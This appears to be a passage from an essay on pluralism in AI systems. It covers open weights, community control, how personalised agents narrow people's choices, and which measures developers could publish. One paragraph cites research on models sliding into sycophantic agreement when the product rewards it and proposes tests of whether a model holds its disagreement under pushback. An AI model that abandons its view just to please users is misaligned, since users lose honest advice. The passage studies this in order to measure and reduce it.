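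How strong the objection is depends on what a model can do. Few communities need one that can design a virus. Developers could release a model's weights openly when tests show that, even after further training by people who download it, the model would add little to what a determined criminal could already do. For more dangerous models, developers could keep the weights private but promise communities long-term access to a fixed version and the means to adapt its values. This protects communities less, because they have to trust the promise, but a contract or a law could make it harder to break.

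Open weights let a community run its own model, which protects it from outsiders, but its leaders can still use the model to control members. If village elders own the only computer and read the logs, the model gives members no more independence from the elders. Members therefore also need privacy and a right to leave the community.

### When personalisation narrows a person

Matz and colleagues found that when personalised agents chose films, books and podcasts, they preserved the differences between people but gave each person less variety. The same could happen with ways of life. An assistant that remembered ten years of a devout woman's questions would have good reason to suggest another religious book and little reason to mention that some people like her have left the faith. The more closely it followed her past interests, the less it would help her find out whether she would prefer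 a different life.

Leaving room for difference is harder for AI agents than for chatbots. A chatbot asked for holiday ideas can describe both a beach trip and a monastery stay, but an agent asked to book the holiday has to choose one. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that pluralistic alignment becomes harder once systems do more than answer isolated prompts.

Some remedies are simple. An assistant could let users see and delete what it remembers about them, or answer a question without using those memories. Users could also ask for, say, one suggestion in ten to come from well outside their usual tastes. These unusual suggestions should differ between users, because giving everyone the same ones would only create a new custom. They should also be optional, because some people, such as a monk living a life of routine, have deliberately given up novelty.

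These features could make the assistant slightly less enjoyable to use day to day, so companies that compete for satisfied users may not offer them. They also can't give users the practice in choosing that Mill valued. An agent could help with that by offering a few real alternatives for important decisions and letting the user choose, while still handling routine tasks, such as booking a train, on its own.

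### What developers could measure and publish

Developers can already check much of this. They could repeat Zhang's test for each new model and report how often a set of answers includes one for people with traditional values. They could also report how many different answers a model gives before and after training, as Li and colleagues did. For personalised agents, they should publish how much users' choices differ from one another and how varied each user's own choices are, since one can rise while the other falls.

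Good results in the laboratory may not hold up in use. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model trained to represent many values may still fail to do so if the product around it rewards agreement. It proposes measuring whether a model keeps its disagreement visible when a user pushes back, and whether it changes its position only for a good reason. A community that has asked for a Quaker assistant should also check how the assistant reaches its conclusions, as well as the conclusions themselves. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one domain, models got similar accuracy scores even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of deciding.

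The most useful test would be a long randomised trial. Companies could ask for volunteers, turn personalisation off for a random half, and compare the two groups a year later. The groups would have to be large because few people try unusual ways of life. If personalised AI advice cut their share from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, one group of 500 would contain about five such people and the other about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In groups of 50,000, the numbers would be about 500 and 200.

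Companies could also publish who may change a model's values, what changed in each version and why, which objections they rejected, and which of their models the rules don't cover. Mushkani suggests recording whether each kind of public authority over a system is documented, partly documented, absent or unknown, without turning the result into a score. This seems wise, because a single pluralism score would soon affect AI companies the way the magazine's rankings affected law schools. If companies released samples of their models' answers, with users' details removed, an Amish historian and a secular feminist could each check whether the model had left out anything that mattered to them.
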